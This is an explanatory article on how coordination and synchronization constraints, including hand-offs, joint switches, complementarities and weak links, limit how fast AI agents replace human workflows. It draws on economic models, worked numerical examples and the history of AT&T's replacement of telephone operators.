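# Coordination, synchronization and the pace at which AI agents replace human work

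## What coordination and synchronization constraints are

A coordination constraint is a limit on how fast work can go because one party's work depends on what others do. For example, a lawyer with a finished draft cannot close the deal until the other side replies, and a factory cannot change a part until its supplier can make the new one. These limits matter to forecasts about artificial intelligence because AI agents do many tasks faster than people, but most paid work still depends on colleagues, customers and regulators who respond at their own pace. Forecasters disagree about how much this slows the replacement of human work.

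An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task of many steps with little direction along the way. A workflow is the ordered set of steps by which one or more parties turn a request into a finished result, such as a settled insurance claim or a new hire. A hand-off is the point at which one person or system passes work to another. Work often stalls at hand-offs because the receiver may be busy, asleep or unsure what the sender meant. A job's hands-on time, the hours that people or machines spend working on it, can therefore be much shorter than its elapsed time, the hours from start to finish, including waiting. An expense claim can easily take ten minutes of hands-on time and three weeks of elapsed time.

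### Two senses of synchronization

Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". They sort dependencies by kind and match each kind with the methods people and computers use to manage it. An ordinary hand-off is a prerequisite constraint, meaning that one activity must finish before the next can begin. For example, a car designer delivers the drawing of a part to the engineer who will plan its manufacture. The engineer starts when the drawing arrives in the in-box, so the two never need to be at their desks at the same hour. A meeting falls under what Malone and Crowston call simultaneity constraints, so someone has to find an hour that suits everybody.

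Many waits in an office come from shared resources, another kind of dependency in the survey. If thirty contracts need one senior lawyer's approval, each contract spends most of its time in a queue, even if the lawyer reads it in a few minutes.

A synchronization constraint is a coordination constraint in which the timing of several parties must match. It takes two forms. In the first, the parties must act at the same moment, as in a meeting or a live negotiation. The burden is usually modest but recurs every time the work is done. The second is a joint switch, a change in practice that is worthwhile only if several parties make it at the same time. *Adoption of standards under uncertainty* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2005) gives the example of a firm that invests in supply-chain software and hopes its partners will have theirs running by the time its own goes live. A joint switch happens once,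 but it can hold up a whole industry for years. Either form can occur without the other. A company whose staff never meet may still be waiting for a joint switch, while a surgical team that must act together every minute may not need anyone else to change anything.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's textbook *Economics, Organization and Management* (1992) also distinguishes synchronization problems from assignment problems. In a synchronization problem, actions must match in time. Eight rowers, for example, gain little from excellent strokes made at different moments. In an assignment problem, several parties could do a task and exactly one should. If an accident calls for one ambulance, a dispatcher fails by sending two or none. In both kinds of problem, the planner knows the form of a good answer in advance, and a mismatch does far more harm than a slightly wrong choice of stroke rate or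 vehicle.

The distinction matters for AI agents because faster machines probably affect the two problems differently. Assignment mostly requires knowing who is free and who has taken what, and software can update that record almost instantly. Synchronization moves at the pace of the slowest party whose presence or consent the work requires, so speeding up everyone else does not help much.

### Limits of other kinds

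Limits of capability, cost and trust also slow the spread of agents, but they are not coordination constraints. Capability is the limit when an agent cannot do a step well enough. Cost is the limit when the agent can do the step, but running it or connecting it to a firm's old systems costs more than paying a person. Trust is the limit when the agent is both able and cheap, but the manager who answers for the result refuses to accept its output without a check.

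To separate these cases, suppose that the agent made no mistakes, cost nothing and had everyone's full confidence. Any remaining wait would be due to coordination. For example, the customer would still have to decide whether to buy, and the other side's board would still not meet until Thursday. In practice the categories overlap, most of all at the approval step. Some approvals exist because a manager doubts the draft, which is a trust limit that better agents should gradually remove. But if two departments must agree on a price, they would have to approve even a perfect draft. Counting all approval time as coordination therefore overstates how long the constraint will last.

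### A worked example: the contract

Suppose a contract takes 80 hours from start to finish, with 24 hours of hands-on work, such as drafting and checking clauses, and 56 hours of waiting for replies, meetings and approvals. If agents do the hands-on work 20 times faster, it takes 1.2 hours. The waiting still takes 56 hours, so the total falls to 57.2 hours, which makes the whole job about 1.4 times faster.

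The general formula comes from computing, where Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a program that engineers cannot speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Amdahl's law is usually written for processors, but it holds for any job whose parts follow one another:

new time / old time = (1 − p) + p/s

Here p is the share of the old time that gets faster and s is the speed-up of that share. For the contract, p is 24/80, or 0.3, and s is 20, so the ratio is 0.7 + 0.015 = 0.715 and the job takes 57.2 hours instead of 80. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 0.7, so the overall speed-up can never pass 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Even with infinitely fast agents, the job would take 56 hours, only 1.2 fewer than with agents that are 20 times faster. Halving the waits without agents would cut the job to 52 hours, and halving them with the 20-times-faster agents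 would cut it to 29.2.

Several writers have applied Amdahl's law to AI. Electric's *Amdahl's Law for AI Agents* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, puts the maximum speedup at 1/H, where H is the fraction of a workflow that requires human judgment. H includes every stop for a person, whether to ask which dashboard the user meant or to get a refund approved. If H is 40%, better agents can make the workflow at most 2.5 times faster. Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models a task as many small decisions, some of which are new to the agent and so need a person. Under Liang's assumptions, better agents reduce the human effort per unit of work, but total human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task unless no decisions need a person. Both arguments concern the time and effort that judgment takes, whereas most of the 56 hours in the contract example are spent waiting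 for somebody to look.

Experimental evidence also suggests that Amdahl's law holds for teams of AI agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports tests in which researchers assigned tasks in advance to each member of a team of language models, then compared the team's completion time with a single model's. Teams gained most when the tasks could run in parallel and almost nothing when each task depended on the one before. Even in the most parallel condition, teams stayed well below the maximum speedup the law allows. A team that also had to divide up the tasks itself would presumably fall further short.

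One reason is that Amdahl's formula leaves out the cost of coordinating. *Avalon-M1* (2026) adds it, for an organization of n agents:

new time / old time = (1 − p) + p/(n × φ × ρ) + d

In this version, φ is the fraction of an agent's time that goes to the task rather than to communication, and ρ is the fraction of the parallel work that is useful after losses to duplication and interference. The last term, d, is delay from coordination that does not overlap with work. The value of φ depends heavily on which agents communicate with each other. Suppose that each channel between two agents takes 2% of each agent's time. In a group of 20 where every agent exchanges messages with every other, each keeps 62% of its time for the task. In a group of 50, each keeps 2%. In a reporting tree, where messages pass only between a superior and its direct subordinates, the average stays at about 96% for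 both group sizes. Adding agents can therefore slow a job down, and how soon that happens depends partly on how the group is designed.

In the contract example, elapsed time fell by under a third but hands-on work fell by 95%, so the 1.43 limit on speedup may not limit replacement. A legal department that used to spend 24 hours of labor on each contract now needs 1.2 hours of machine time, and it can work on other contracts while it waits. Amdahl's law measures how much sooner a fixed job can be finished, but John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems. If the department fills the same 24 hands-on hours with 20 times as much work, it completes in 80 hours what would once have taken 536, a 6.7-fold gain. That figure assumes that the waiting does not grow with the work, but it will grow if the other side must read 20 times as many pages.

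A long elapsed time delays results. It limits the replacement of workers only where the people who cause the wait do something the firm cannot do without, or where slow feedback delays the redesign of the workflow.

### A worked example: five parties

In a joint switch, the obstacle is whether the change happens at all, so Amdahl's law is the wrong tool. Suppose a company wants agents to settle its invoices from end to end, which works only if the company, its main customer, their two banks and the auditor all adopt the same procedure. Each has a 0.8 probability of being ready. If their readiness is independent, the probability that all five are ready is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the switch is more likely than not to fail even though each party is likely to be ready. Raising the joint probability to 0.8 would require each party's probability to be about 0.96.

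Independence is a strong assumption, and the true joint chance can be higher or lower than it implies. If each of the five parties has a 0.8 chance of being ready, the chance that all of them are ready can lie anywhere from zero to 0.8. It rises when the same cause makes everyone ready, such as a regulator's ruling or a shared software supplier, or when parties follow one another's lead. It falls when they compete for the same few specialists, so that one party's progress delays another's, or when each would like the others to go first.

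Ostrovsky and Schwarz worked out when that last motive prevents a standard from being adopted. In their model, every firm picks a target date for complying with a new standard, but the actual date slips by an unpredictable amount. A firm that complies early incurs a waiting cost, c, in each period until the last firm is ready. After that it earns a benefit, d, in each period. The firm's "support ratio" is c/(c + d). If firms are patient, the standard is viable only when their support ratios add up to less than one. With five identical firms, each ratio must be below one fifth, so the benefit must be more than four times the waiting cost. With two identical firms, the benefit need only exceed the waiting cost. Above the threshold, however small the slippage, every firm does best by trying to be last, and the standard is never adopted even though all of them want it.

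The result depends on the firms choosing their dates at the same time. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner had shown in 1985 that if firms decide one after another, and all would gain from the change, then all will change. Ostrovsky and Schwarz reconcile the two findings with a model in which firms watch each other and can begin to comply once another firm has done so. Farrell and Saloner's hopeful result is a good approximation when compliance is quick, and the pessimistic result is a good one when compliance is slow. AI agents could therefore loosen the constraint indirectly, by cutting the time a firm needs to rewrite its software and manuals. Following a leader would then be easier, and fewer firms would have reason to wait.

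Institutions can also help. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, defines a coordination problem as combining a need to act consistently with "strategic risk about what others will do", and a contract has to deal with that risk. Milgrom, in the summary of a research grant, suggests that a more centralized approach can sometimes free firms that are stuck when decisions strongly reinforce one another. This is a reason to expect joint switches to go faster inside one company than between companies. Central control still leaves some waiting, however. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Synchronization under uncertainty*, study a single decision-maker who schedules several activities that are valuable only together. Because nobody knows exactly how long each activity will take, some finish early and wait for the others even under the best schedule.

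### Where the four views part

There are four competing views on how much these constraints slow the replacement of human workflows. One is that the remaining human steps set the pace. It draws on Amdahl's law and on O-ring production, in which the qualities of all tasks multiply, so one poorly done task spoils the whole. Another is that an organization must change as a whole because its practices are complementary, meaning that doing more of one raises the return to doing another. Some economists disagree with both views and expect agents to take over whole chains of steps at once, which would remove many hand-offs instead of speeding up the work between them. The most radical view is that firms made of AI agents will coordinate better than people do and will outcompete firms that still wait for people. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much work requires people to be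 present at the same time, whether faster individual work makes a firm faster, and whether agents can carry on without waiting for people. It also matters whether customers and regulators have to change too, and whether a new or reorganized firm can avoid the constraint by never building the old workflow.

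## The view that the remaining human steps set the pace

If agents do nine tenths of a job very well, the result may still be no better than the tenth that a person does. Economists who stress this point accept that AI may take over many tasks quickly, but they expect the total gain to come slowly because the steps people still do limit the value of the other steps. They have modeled the idea for a single product, a single job and a whole economy.

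### Tasks whose qualities multiply

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, describes a production process of n tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product. The name comes from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each worker has a quality, q, which is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of making the product worthless or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

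output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where B is output per worker when everyone works perfectly. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot make up for quality, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

Suppose a product takes ten tasks, each done at a quality of 0.9. It keeps 0.9^10, or about 0.35, of its full value. If agents raise nine of the tasks to 0.99 and a person still does the tenth at 0.9, the figure rises to about 0.82. The tenth task is now the main limit, since perfecting it would add more than perfecting the other nine together. Improving it is also more valuable than before, because raising one task from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.035 when the other nine are at 0.9 and 0.082 when they are at 0.99.

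In one version of the model in Kremer's paper, workers do tasks in sequence and can discard a defective item before more work goes into it. The most reliable workers then end up at the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most accumulated work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands. By this logic, people would keep the final steps only as long as they make fewer mistakes than agents.

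### Where the saved time goes

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to one worker's job. The worker has h hours to divide among n tasks. The quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity, and the job's output is the product of the n qualities. The firm can also rent a machine that does one task at a fixed quality, θ. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the consequences. Without machines, the worker does best to spend h/n hours on every task, so

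output = (ah/n)^n

When machines do k of the tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the rest:

output = θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Gans and Goldfarb call this shift of time the "focus" mechanism. For example, suppose a worker has four tasks and an eight-hour day, and two hours of work on a task produces a quality of 1, the same as a machine.

| Tasks done by machines | Hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output | Value of an extra hour of work |
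|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.37 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | none | none | 1 | 0 |

All four machines are equally good, but the first two raise output, the third adds nothing and the fourth cuts output by three quarters. Comparing machine and worker one task at a time is therefore misleading, because each machine changes how well the worker does everything else. The first machine would be useful even at a quality of 0.43, less than half the worker's own. A machine would need a quality of 4 to match the worker at the last task.

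Firms also adopt machines in bundles. Suppose each machine costs 1.6 to rent, measured in units of the job's original output. One machine adds 1.37 and two add 3, so renting either number loses money. If the machines then get 3% better, two add 3.24 and cost 3.2, while one still loses money. The firm goes from no machines to two in a single step, although the technology improved smoothly. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives another reason for a slow start: doing one task keeps a worker good at related ones. Workers therefore go on doing some tasks that machines could do, and automating the first few adds little or nothing to output.

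The last column of the table shows why labor income can rise. An extra hour of the worker's time is worth twice as much with two machines as with none, because the worker's better work multiplies a larger output. With three machines, the extra hour is worth the same as with none, and with four its value is zero.

These gains are too large to be forecasts. They depend on quality rising in proportion to time without limit, and a nurse with twice as long to check a chart will not check it twice as well. If quality stopped improving after two hours, output in the example would never rise above 1, and the firm would probably use the saved hours to employ fewer people. Workers may also spend the saved time on something other than their bottleneck tasks. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a representative survey of Korean workers in which the correlation between time saved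 with generative AI and change in output was 0.008. If workers had spent the saved time on their bottleneck tasks, those who saved more should have reported larger gains in output, but they did not.

Exposure indices, the usual way of measuring which jobs AI threatens, score a job by the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. By one well-known estimate, which Imas cites, language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers. Gans and Goldfarb use the model to argue that such indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements. In the example above, a job with two automated tasks would score 50%, even though the worker's time is most valuable at that point.

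The error can run the other way for jobs with few tasks. Long-haul truck drivers score lower than management consultants on many indices, but their work is mostly driving, so a machine that drives well could end the job. Imas points out that a firm saves the whole wage only when it automates the last task, so it has the most reason to spend money on that one. A reader's comment under the essay concludes that, under O-ring production, firms may wait until nearly every task in a white-collar job can be automated and then replace the job almost overnight.

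Employment can also fall while every job keeps some human tasks. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Lawyers freed from document review might spend the time on strategy and attract more clients. But if clients want no more legal work than before, fewer lawyers will be employed.

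### Weak links in the whole economy

A weak link is a step whose slow or poor performance limits total output however good the other steps are. The harmonic mean gives a simple illustration. Suppose one tenth of the weight in production belongs to tasks that stay manual, with output fixed at 1, and machines raise the output of all other tasks to x:

total output = 1 / (0.1/1 + 0.9/x)

The total is 5.3 at x = 10 and 9.2 at x = 100, and it can never pass 10, however productive the machines become. The algebra is the same as in Amdahl's law, but here it describes an economy's output instead of how long a job takes.

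In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a growth model on this kind of production. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper than people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The harmonic mean corresponds to σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which lowers the ceiling in the example from 10 to about 2.7. At 0.75 the ceiling would be 1,000, and at 1 or above there would be no ceiling.

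Much therefore depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 partly because estimates of how easily capital replaces labor are almost always below 1, and in their model those estimates are upper bounds for σ. They also observe that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect this if scarcer inputs limit the gains from more computing. Neither piece of evidence comes from machines that can do most office work, so σ could be different for AI agents.

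Jones and Tonetti first calculate how much GDP would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. If those were the tasks that software now does, which make up about 2% of the economy, GDP would rise by less than 2%. If they were half of all the work people are paid for, which makes up roughly a third of the economy, GDP would rise by about 18%.

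The ceiling depends heavily on the assumption that the other tasks stay the same. Workers whose tasks disappear can move to the tasks that remain. If people were equally good at everything and all of them moved into the manual tenth, Jones and Tonetti's formula for labor productivity would give a ceiling of 100 instead of 10, or about 27 with σ at 0.3. How close an economy could get would depend on how well displaced workers could do the remaining tasks, for example whether an accountant could do the work of an electrician.

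Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers move and lets machines take over more tasks each year. To calibrate it, they estimate that the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Over that period, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra capital and labor do not explain.

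In the forecasts, automation produces more ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to weak links of this kind.

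The historical estimates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when each became automated, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what the tool reported, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Growth may also exceed the fast scenario. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. It gives growth in Jones's fastest case as 13%, which is higher than in the March version of the paper. That version warns that its numbers may change.

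In the weak-link model, society's gains from automation are limited, but slow growth is compatible with machines replacing human work very quickly. In the calculation where GDP rises by 18%, machines have taken over half of all paid work.

### What a claim about timing needs

These models leave out waiting. Kremer assumes for most of the paper that all tasks happen at once, and the sequential version has an order but no delays. Gans and Goldfarb's worker never has to wait for a machine or a colleague, and Jones and Tonetti add up each task's output regardless of order. A weak link in O-ring production lowers quality, as a fast but careless proofreader does. A manager who takes three weeks to give the right answer delays the work without lowering its quality.

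To get from weak links to a coordination constraint, one has to add an order of work and a limit on how much each person can handle. Suppose a lawyer can approve ten contracts a day on average. If contracts arrive at random and the time each one needs also varies at random, the simplest formula from queueing theory is

average days from arrival to approval = 1 / (10 − contracts arriving per day)

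With five contracts arriving a day, each takes a fifth of a day to get through. With nine, each takes a full day, and with 9.9, ten days. Above ten, the queue grows indefinitely. Faster agents can therefore lengthen the wait at a human step, as when AI-written code piles up for review. But the firm could shorten the queue by hiring a second lawyer. The limit lasts only if the approval must come from a particular person or office, which is a different kind of scarcity from Kremer's shortage of good chefs.

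Hand-offs also take time. In the model of *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, when a job is split between workers, each person who receives the work has to reconstruct what came before. A firm may leave a task with a person even though a machine could do it, because handing over the context would take longer than doing the task.

A synchronization constraint such as a meeting also requires people to be free at the same time, and their chances of being free multiply, much like the terms in Kremer's model. If four people are each free half the time, and their schedules are independent, all four are free in one hour out of sixteen. If agents that are always available replace two of them, the figure rises to one hour in four. Automation can therefore ease this constraint long before it replaces everyone, provided the other side accepts an agent in the meeting.

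None of the three models shows whether waiting for human steps would slow the replacement of workers as well as the delivery of work, since that depends on whether a firm could do without the people who cause the wait. The models give good reasons to expect human steps to become more valuable as agents improve, but little basis for estimating how long anyone will wait for those steps.

### Whether the human steps keep shrinking

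The tenfold ceiling applies only while a tenth of the work is manual. If the manual share falls to a twentieth, the ceiling rises to twentyfold, and at a hundredth it is a hundredfold. Firms have strong reason to work on whatever is scarce, and Jones and Tonetti's estimates suggest that they have been doing so for seventy years. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that agents may also take over a step that people do better simply because the neighboring steps are automated.

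Economic theory gives this objection some support. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines get better at tasks as data accumulates. When tasks are complements, weak links hold back output, but capital also flows disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, which helps to eliminate the weak links. The paper concludes that machines do everything in the long run.

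The last human steps may be automated slowly. In one case that Farboodi and colleagues study, the share of tasks left to people declines as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the one before. For example, if the share were inversely proportional to time and stood at 20% after ten years, it would reach 10% after twenty years and 5% only after forty. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that growth accelerates only once automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, so even with steady progress the acceleration would come late.

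Jones and Tonetti's simulations suggest that whether the last tasks are ever automated matters less than this exchange implies. In their slower scenario, an economy where people keep 3% of tasks forever is indistinguishable for 75 years from one that automates everything. The speed at which machines take over the earlier tasks matters far more. Growth is 2.5% in 2075 in the slower scenario, while income becomes infinite before 2060 in the faster one. Historical averages are not enough to determine that speed, because AI may learn many tasks at once.

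Human work may also move instead of disappearing. In Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, a podcast interview, Goldfarb accepts that with enough data a machine can learn to predict human judgment, and that people then "move up the stack" to broader decisions. But he doubts that there will always be enough data, because tastes change and many goals are never written down. One example is the manager responsible for AI at a large healthcare organization, who hears from at least 20 vendors a week and picks one or two of their products. The manager has to know which decisions colleagues will give up, who has the power to resist a new tool and who will merely be unhappy about it. Goldfarb thinks an AI could do this in principle but is a long way from doing so. Much of the difficulty is getting other people to change how they work, and better performance at any single task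 does not solve that.

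## The view that whole organizations must change together

A company may gain little from capable AI agents even when none of its remaining human steps is slow, because its jobs, budgets and software all fit the old way of working. On this view, the pace of replacement depends on departments changing together, sometimes along with customers and suppliers. A firm can fix a slow step by adding staff or machines there, but extra capacity in one place does not produce a coordinated change.

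### Why no single step pays

The theory comes from manufacturing. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) observed that factories were replacing mass production with flexible equipment, more products, better quality, quicker responses to the market and new forms of organization. In their model of the firm, these changes arrive together because they are complements. For example, a machine that can change products in minutes is worth much more to a company that sells fifty products than to one that sells one. Their mathematics does not require adjustments to be small and smooth, so it can describe a firm for which making only some of the changes is worse than making none.

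Suppose a company's yearly output depends on its tools and its organization as follows:

| | Old organization | New organization |
|---|---|---|
| Old tools | 100 | 90 |
| New tools | 95 | 130 |

New tools lower output by 5 under the old organization and raise it by 40 under the new one. The difference between these effects, 45, measures how strongly tools and organization complement each other.

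If the head of technology controls the tools and the head of operations controls the organization, neither gains by moving first, because buying new tools without reorganizing costs the company 5 and reorganizing without new tools costs it 10. A pilot project will also mislead them, because a department that tries the new tools under the old rules will report a small loss, even though the same tools would be very profitable in a reorganized company.

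Neither manager needs much confidence that the other will switch. If both care only about the company's output and must commit at the same time, the head of technology should switch if there is more than a one in nine chance that operations will. The head of operations needs a chance of more than two in nine that technology will. Coordination gets harder as more departments are involved. If four other managers all had to switch, and a partial change were worth no more than in the table, the head of operations would need each of them to be about 69% likely to switch. Managers paid on their own department's results may also resist a change that helps the company.

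A chief executive can order both changes, and an outside shock can force everyone to change, as the pandemic did when it moved office work online in 2020. A patient company can also buy the tools first and take two years to reorganize, losing 5 a year during that time and gaining 30 a year afterward. *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (2000) shows that when each upgrade has a fixed cost, a firm may do best to upgrade even very strong complements at different dates. Complementarity alone therefore does not explain long delays. A likelier cause is that nobody knows in advance what the new organization should look like, and no company's accounts can show the 130 until somebody has built that organization.

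Survey evidence fits the theory but does not prove it. *Change and complementarities in the new competitive landscape*, a study of European firms from 1992 to 1996, found that the benefits of organizational innovations depended on how firms combined them. High-performing firms also innovated more than low-performing ones, but this may be because well-run firms do more of everything, including reorganizing.

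### When better decisions upset other decisions

*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) offers one reason, missing from the table, why new tools could lower output. AI makes decisions vary more, which hurts any other decision that has to match them. The paper's example is a retailer that decides what to recommend to each customer and what to keep in stock. Without AI, the retailer recommends its best-seller to everyone, so the warehouse staff know what to stock. AI lets it recommend what each customer wants, but if the warehouse staff cannot see the recommendations, they keep preparing for the best-seller and often stock the wrong items.

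In the model, a correct recommendation is worth α and stock that matches the recommendation is worth γ. If both are right, the retailer can earn a larger amount, β, which exceeds α + γ. The best-seller is the right recommendation with probability ρ. Modularity, m, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far each decision keeps its value when the other goes wrong. The expected returns are

without AI: m(ρα + γ) + (1 − m)ρβ

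with AI alone: m(α + ργ) + (1 − m)ρβ

with AI and communication: m(α + γ) + (1 − m)β − (1 − ρ)c

where c is the cost of telling the warehouse that a recommendation differs from the best-seller. Take α = 6, γ = 4, β = 15, ρ = 0.5 and c = 1:

| | Fully modular (m = 1) | Fully integrated (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 7 | 7.5 |
| AI alone | 8 | 7.5 |
| AI and communication | 9.5 | 14.5 |

The integrated retailer gains nothing from AI alone. AI makes its recommendations always right, but it earns money only when the stock is right too, which still happens half the time. Splitting its operations into independent modules would earn it 8 but give up the extra value of getting both decisions right together. Connecting the two decisions instead would nearly double its return. The best structure therefore depends on whether the firm changes how its departments communicate.

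Adopting AI can even lower a firm's return. If the values of α and γ are swapped, so that matching matters more than accuracy, the modular retailer's return falls from 8 to 7 when it adopts AI without other changes, even though the AI in the model never makes a mistake.

Agrawal and colleagues follow the economist Timothy Bresnahan in using Amazon as an example of a modular retailer. A customer may buy a second-best product from Amazon because it is in stock, so the company can improve its recommendations without changing much else. Stitch Fix, which picks clothes and mails them to customers, is closer to the integrated case. If a customer sends a shirt back, the company gains nothing from having stocked it.

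The model makes communication look easier than it usually is, because it assumes that every message arrives and is clear, and that both decision-makers want the same thing. A real warehouse may have its own targets, and it may have ordered its stock three months ago. However, Agrawal and colleagues note that a machine's prediction is easier to pass on than a person's. If agents make both decisions, they could exchange messages with almost no effort. It would be harder to get the people in charge of each department to let the agents act on those messages.

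### How AT&T replaced its telephone operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, use company archives, newspapers and census records to study how slowly machines replaced telephone operators. In the early network, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this in 1889, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It converted its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

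AT&T had good reasons to replace its operators quickly. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so an area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. By the 1920s operators made up over half of the company's workforce, and it could not find enough qualified young women to hire. AT&T also had plenty of capital and made its own equipment. But almost everything else it did depended on an operator connecting each call.

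Some of the necessary changes were physical. Exchanges needed new switches and wiring, and sometimes new buildings. Customers needed telephones with dials. Because the network could not convert everywhere at once, AT&T needed switchboards that could link manual and automatic exchanges. Numbering also had to change, because in large cities a telephone number consisted of an exchange's name and four digits, and callers could not dial a name. AT&T therefore put letters next to the numbers on the dial, so that callers could enter the first part of the name. It then had to issue new numbers and directories.

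Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who were having trouble. Each exchange had to give these tasks to someone else or find another way to do them. It also had to hire mechanics for the new equipment and keep enough operators through the final months, even though many of their jobs were about to disappear.

Customers had to learn to dial. Telephone companies taught them through newspapers, radio, movie previews and demonstrations, but some people resented having to place their own calls. Pricing also had to change, because automation replaced wages with the fixed cost of machines. Regulators had to approve any new rates. The job losses led to hearings in Congress.

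Feigenbaum and Gross's model shows why automating only part of such a system may not pay. Suppose a product requires two connected tasks. Automating either one saves 15 cents per unit, and doing both the same way, whether with people or machines, saves another 20 cents. If the product costs 80 cents when people do both tasks, automating one raises the cost to 85 cents even if the machine is free, because the firm gains 15 cents but loses 20. Automating both lowers the cost to 50 cents.

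Ninety years overstates the time a joint switch takes, because automatic switches did not match operators' speed and accuracy until about 1917. The first thirty years of delay reflect both an immature machine and a company that was not ready for it, and the evidence does not show how much each mattered. In 1917 AT&T began advising its subsidiaries to automate in large cities, and dial service reached 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

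Most of the remaining delay had to do with small towns, and the later decades are mainly evidence about cost. In Feigenbaum and Gross's account, the savings from automation grow with the square of the number of subscribers, so a town with a tenth as many subscribers saves about a hundredth as much. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least started to automate, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

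Once a town was ready, the switch could be quick, since most of the towns and cities in the study were small enough to convert all at once. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that a conversion cut the number of operators in a city by nearly half. Nationally, however, the number of operators in the industry rose from about 140,000 in 1920 to nearly 190,000 in 1930 because the network was growing fast. An operator who followed national employment figures would have had little warning that her own exchange was about to switch.

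AI agents should need fewer physical changes than automatic telephone switching did. They run on computers that companies already own and can read ordinary language, so companies don't have to do anything like replace every customer's telephone. The changes to jobs, prices and customers' habits have closer parallels with AI agents. The telephone case also offers little evidence about tasks that stand alone. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast telephone switching with washing machines, which replaced hand laundering without requiring much else to change. An agent that checks transactions for fraud may also require few other changes.

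### What companies see during the change

A company that reorganizes has to pay for the change before it benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the result a productivity J-curve in 2021. As Feigenbaum and Gross summarize the argument, a major new technology requires intangible investments, such as training and the redesign of jobs, which can delay measured productivity gains but lead to a take-off later. The wages of the people doing this work are counted as a cost, but much of what they create is not counted as output.

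In the earlier example, suppose the company buys new tools and then spends two years reorganizing, which uses up staff time worth 10 a year. Its measured output falls from 100 to 85 for two years, then jumps to 130. One year at the new level makes up for the shortfall. But during the first two years, the company's figures look much like those of a company whose tools do not work. Weak early results are therefore poor evidence for or against this view.

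Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply the idea to society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think "the speed of human and organizational change" will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They criticize people who stop at this observation, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators could work differently. On their account, the delay depends partly on how hard institutions try to shorten it. The essay announces a new research organization and its agenda, and does not estimate how long any of these changes will take.

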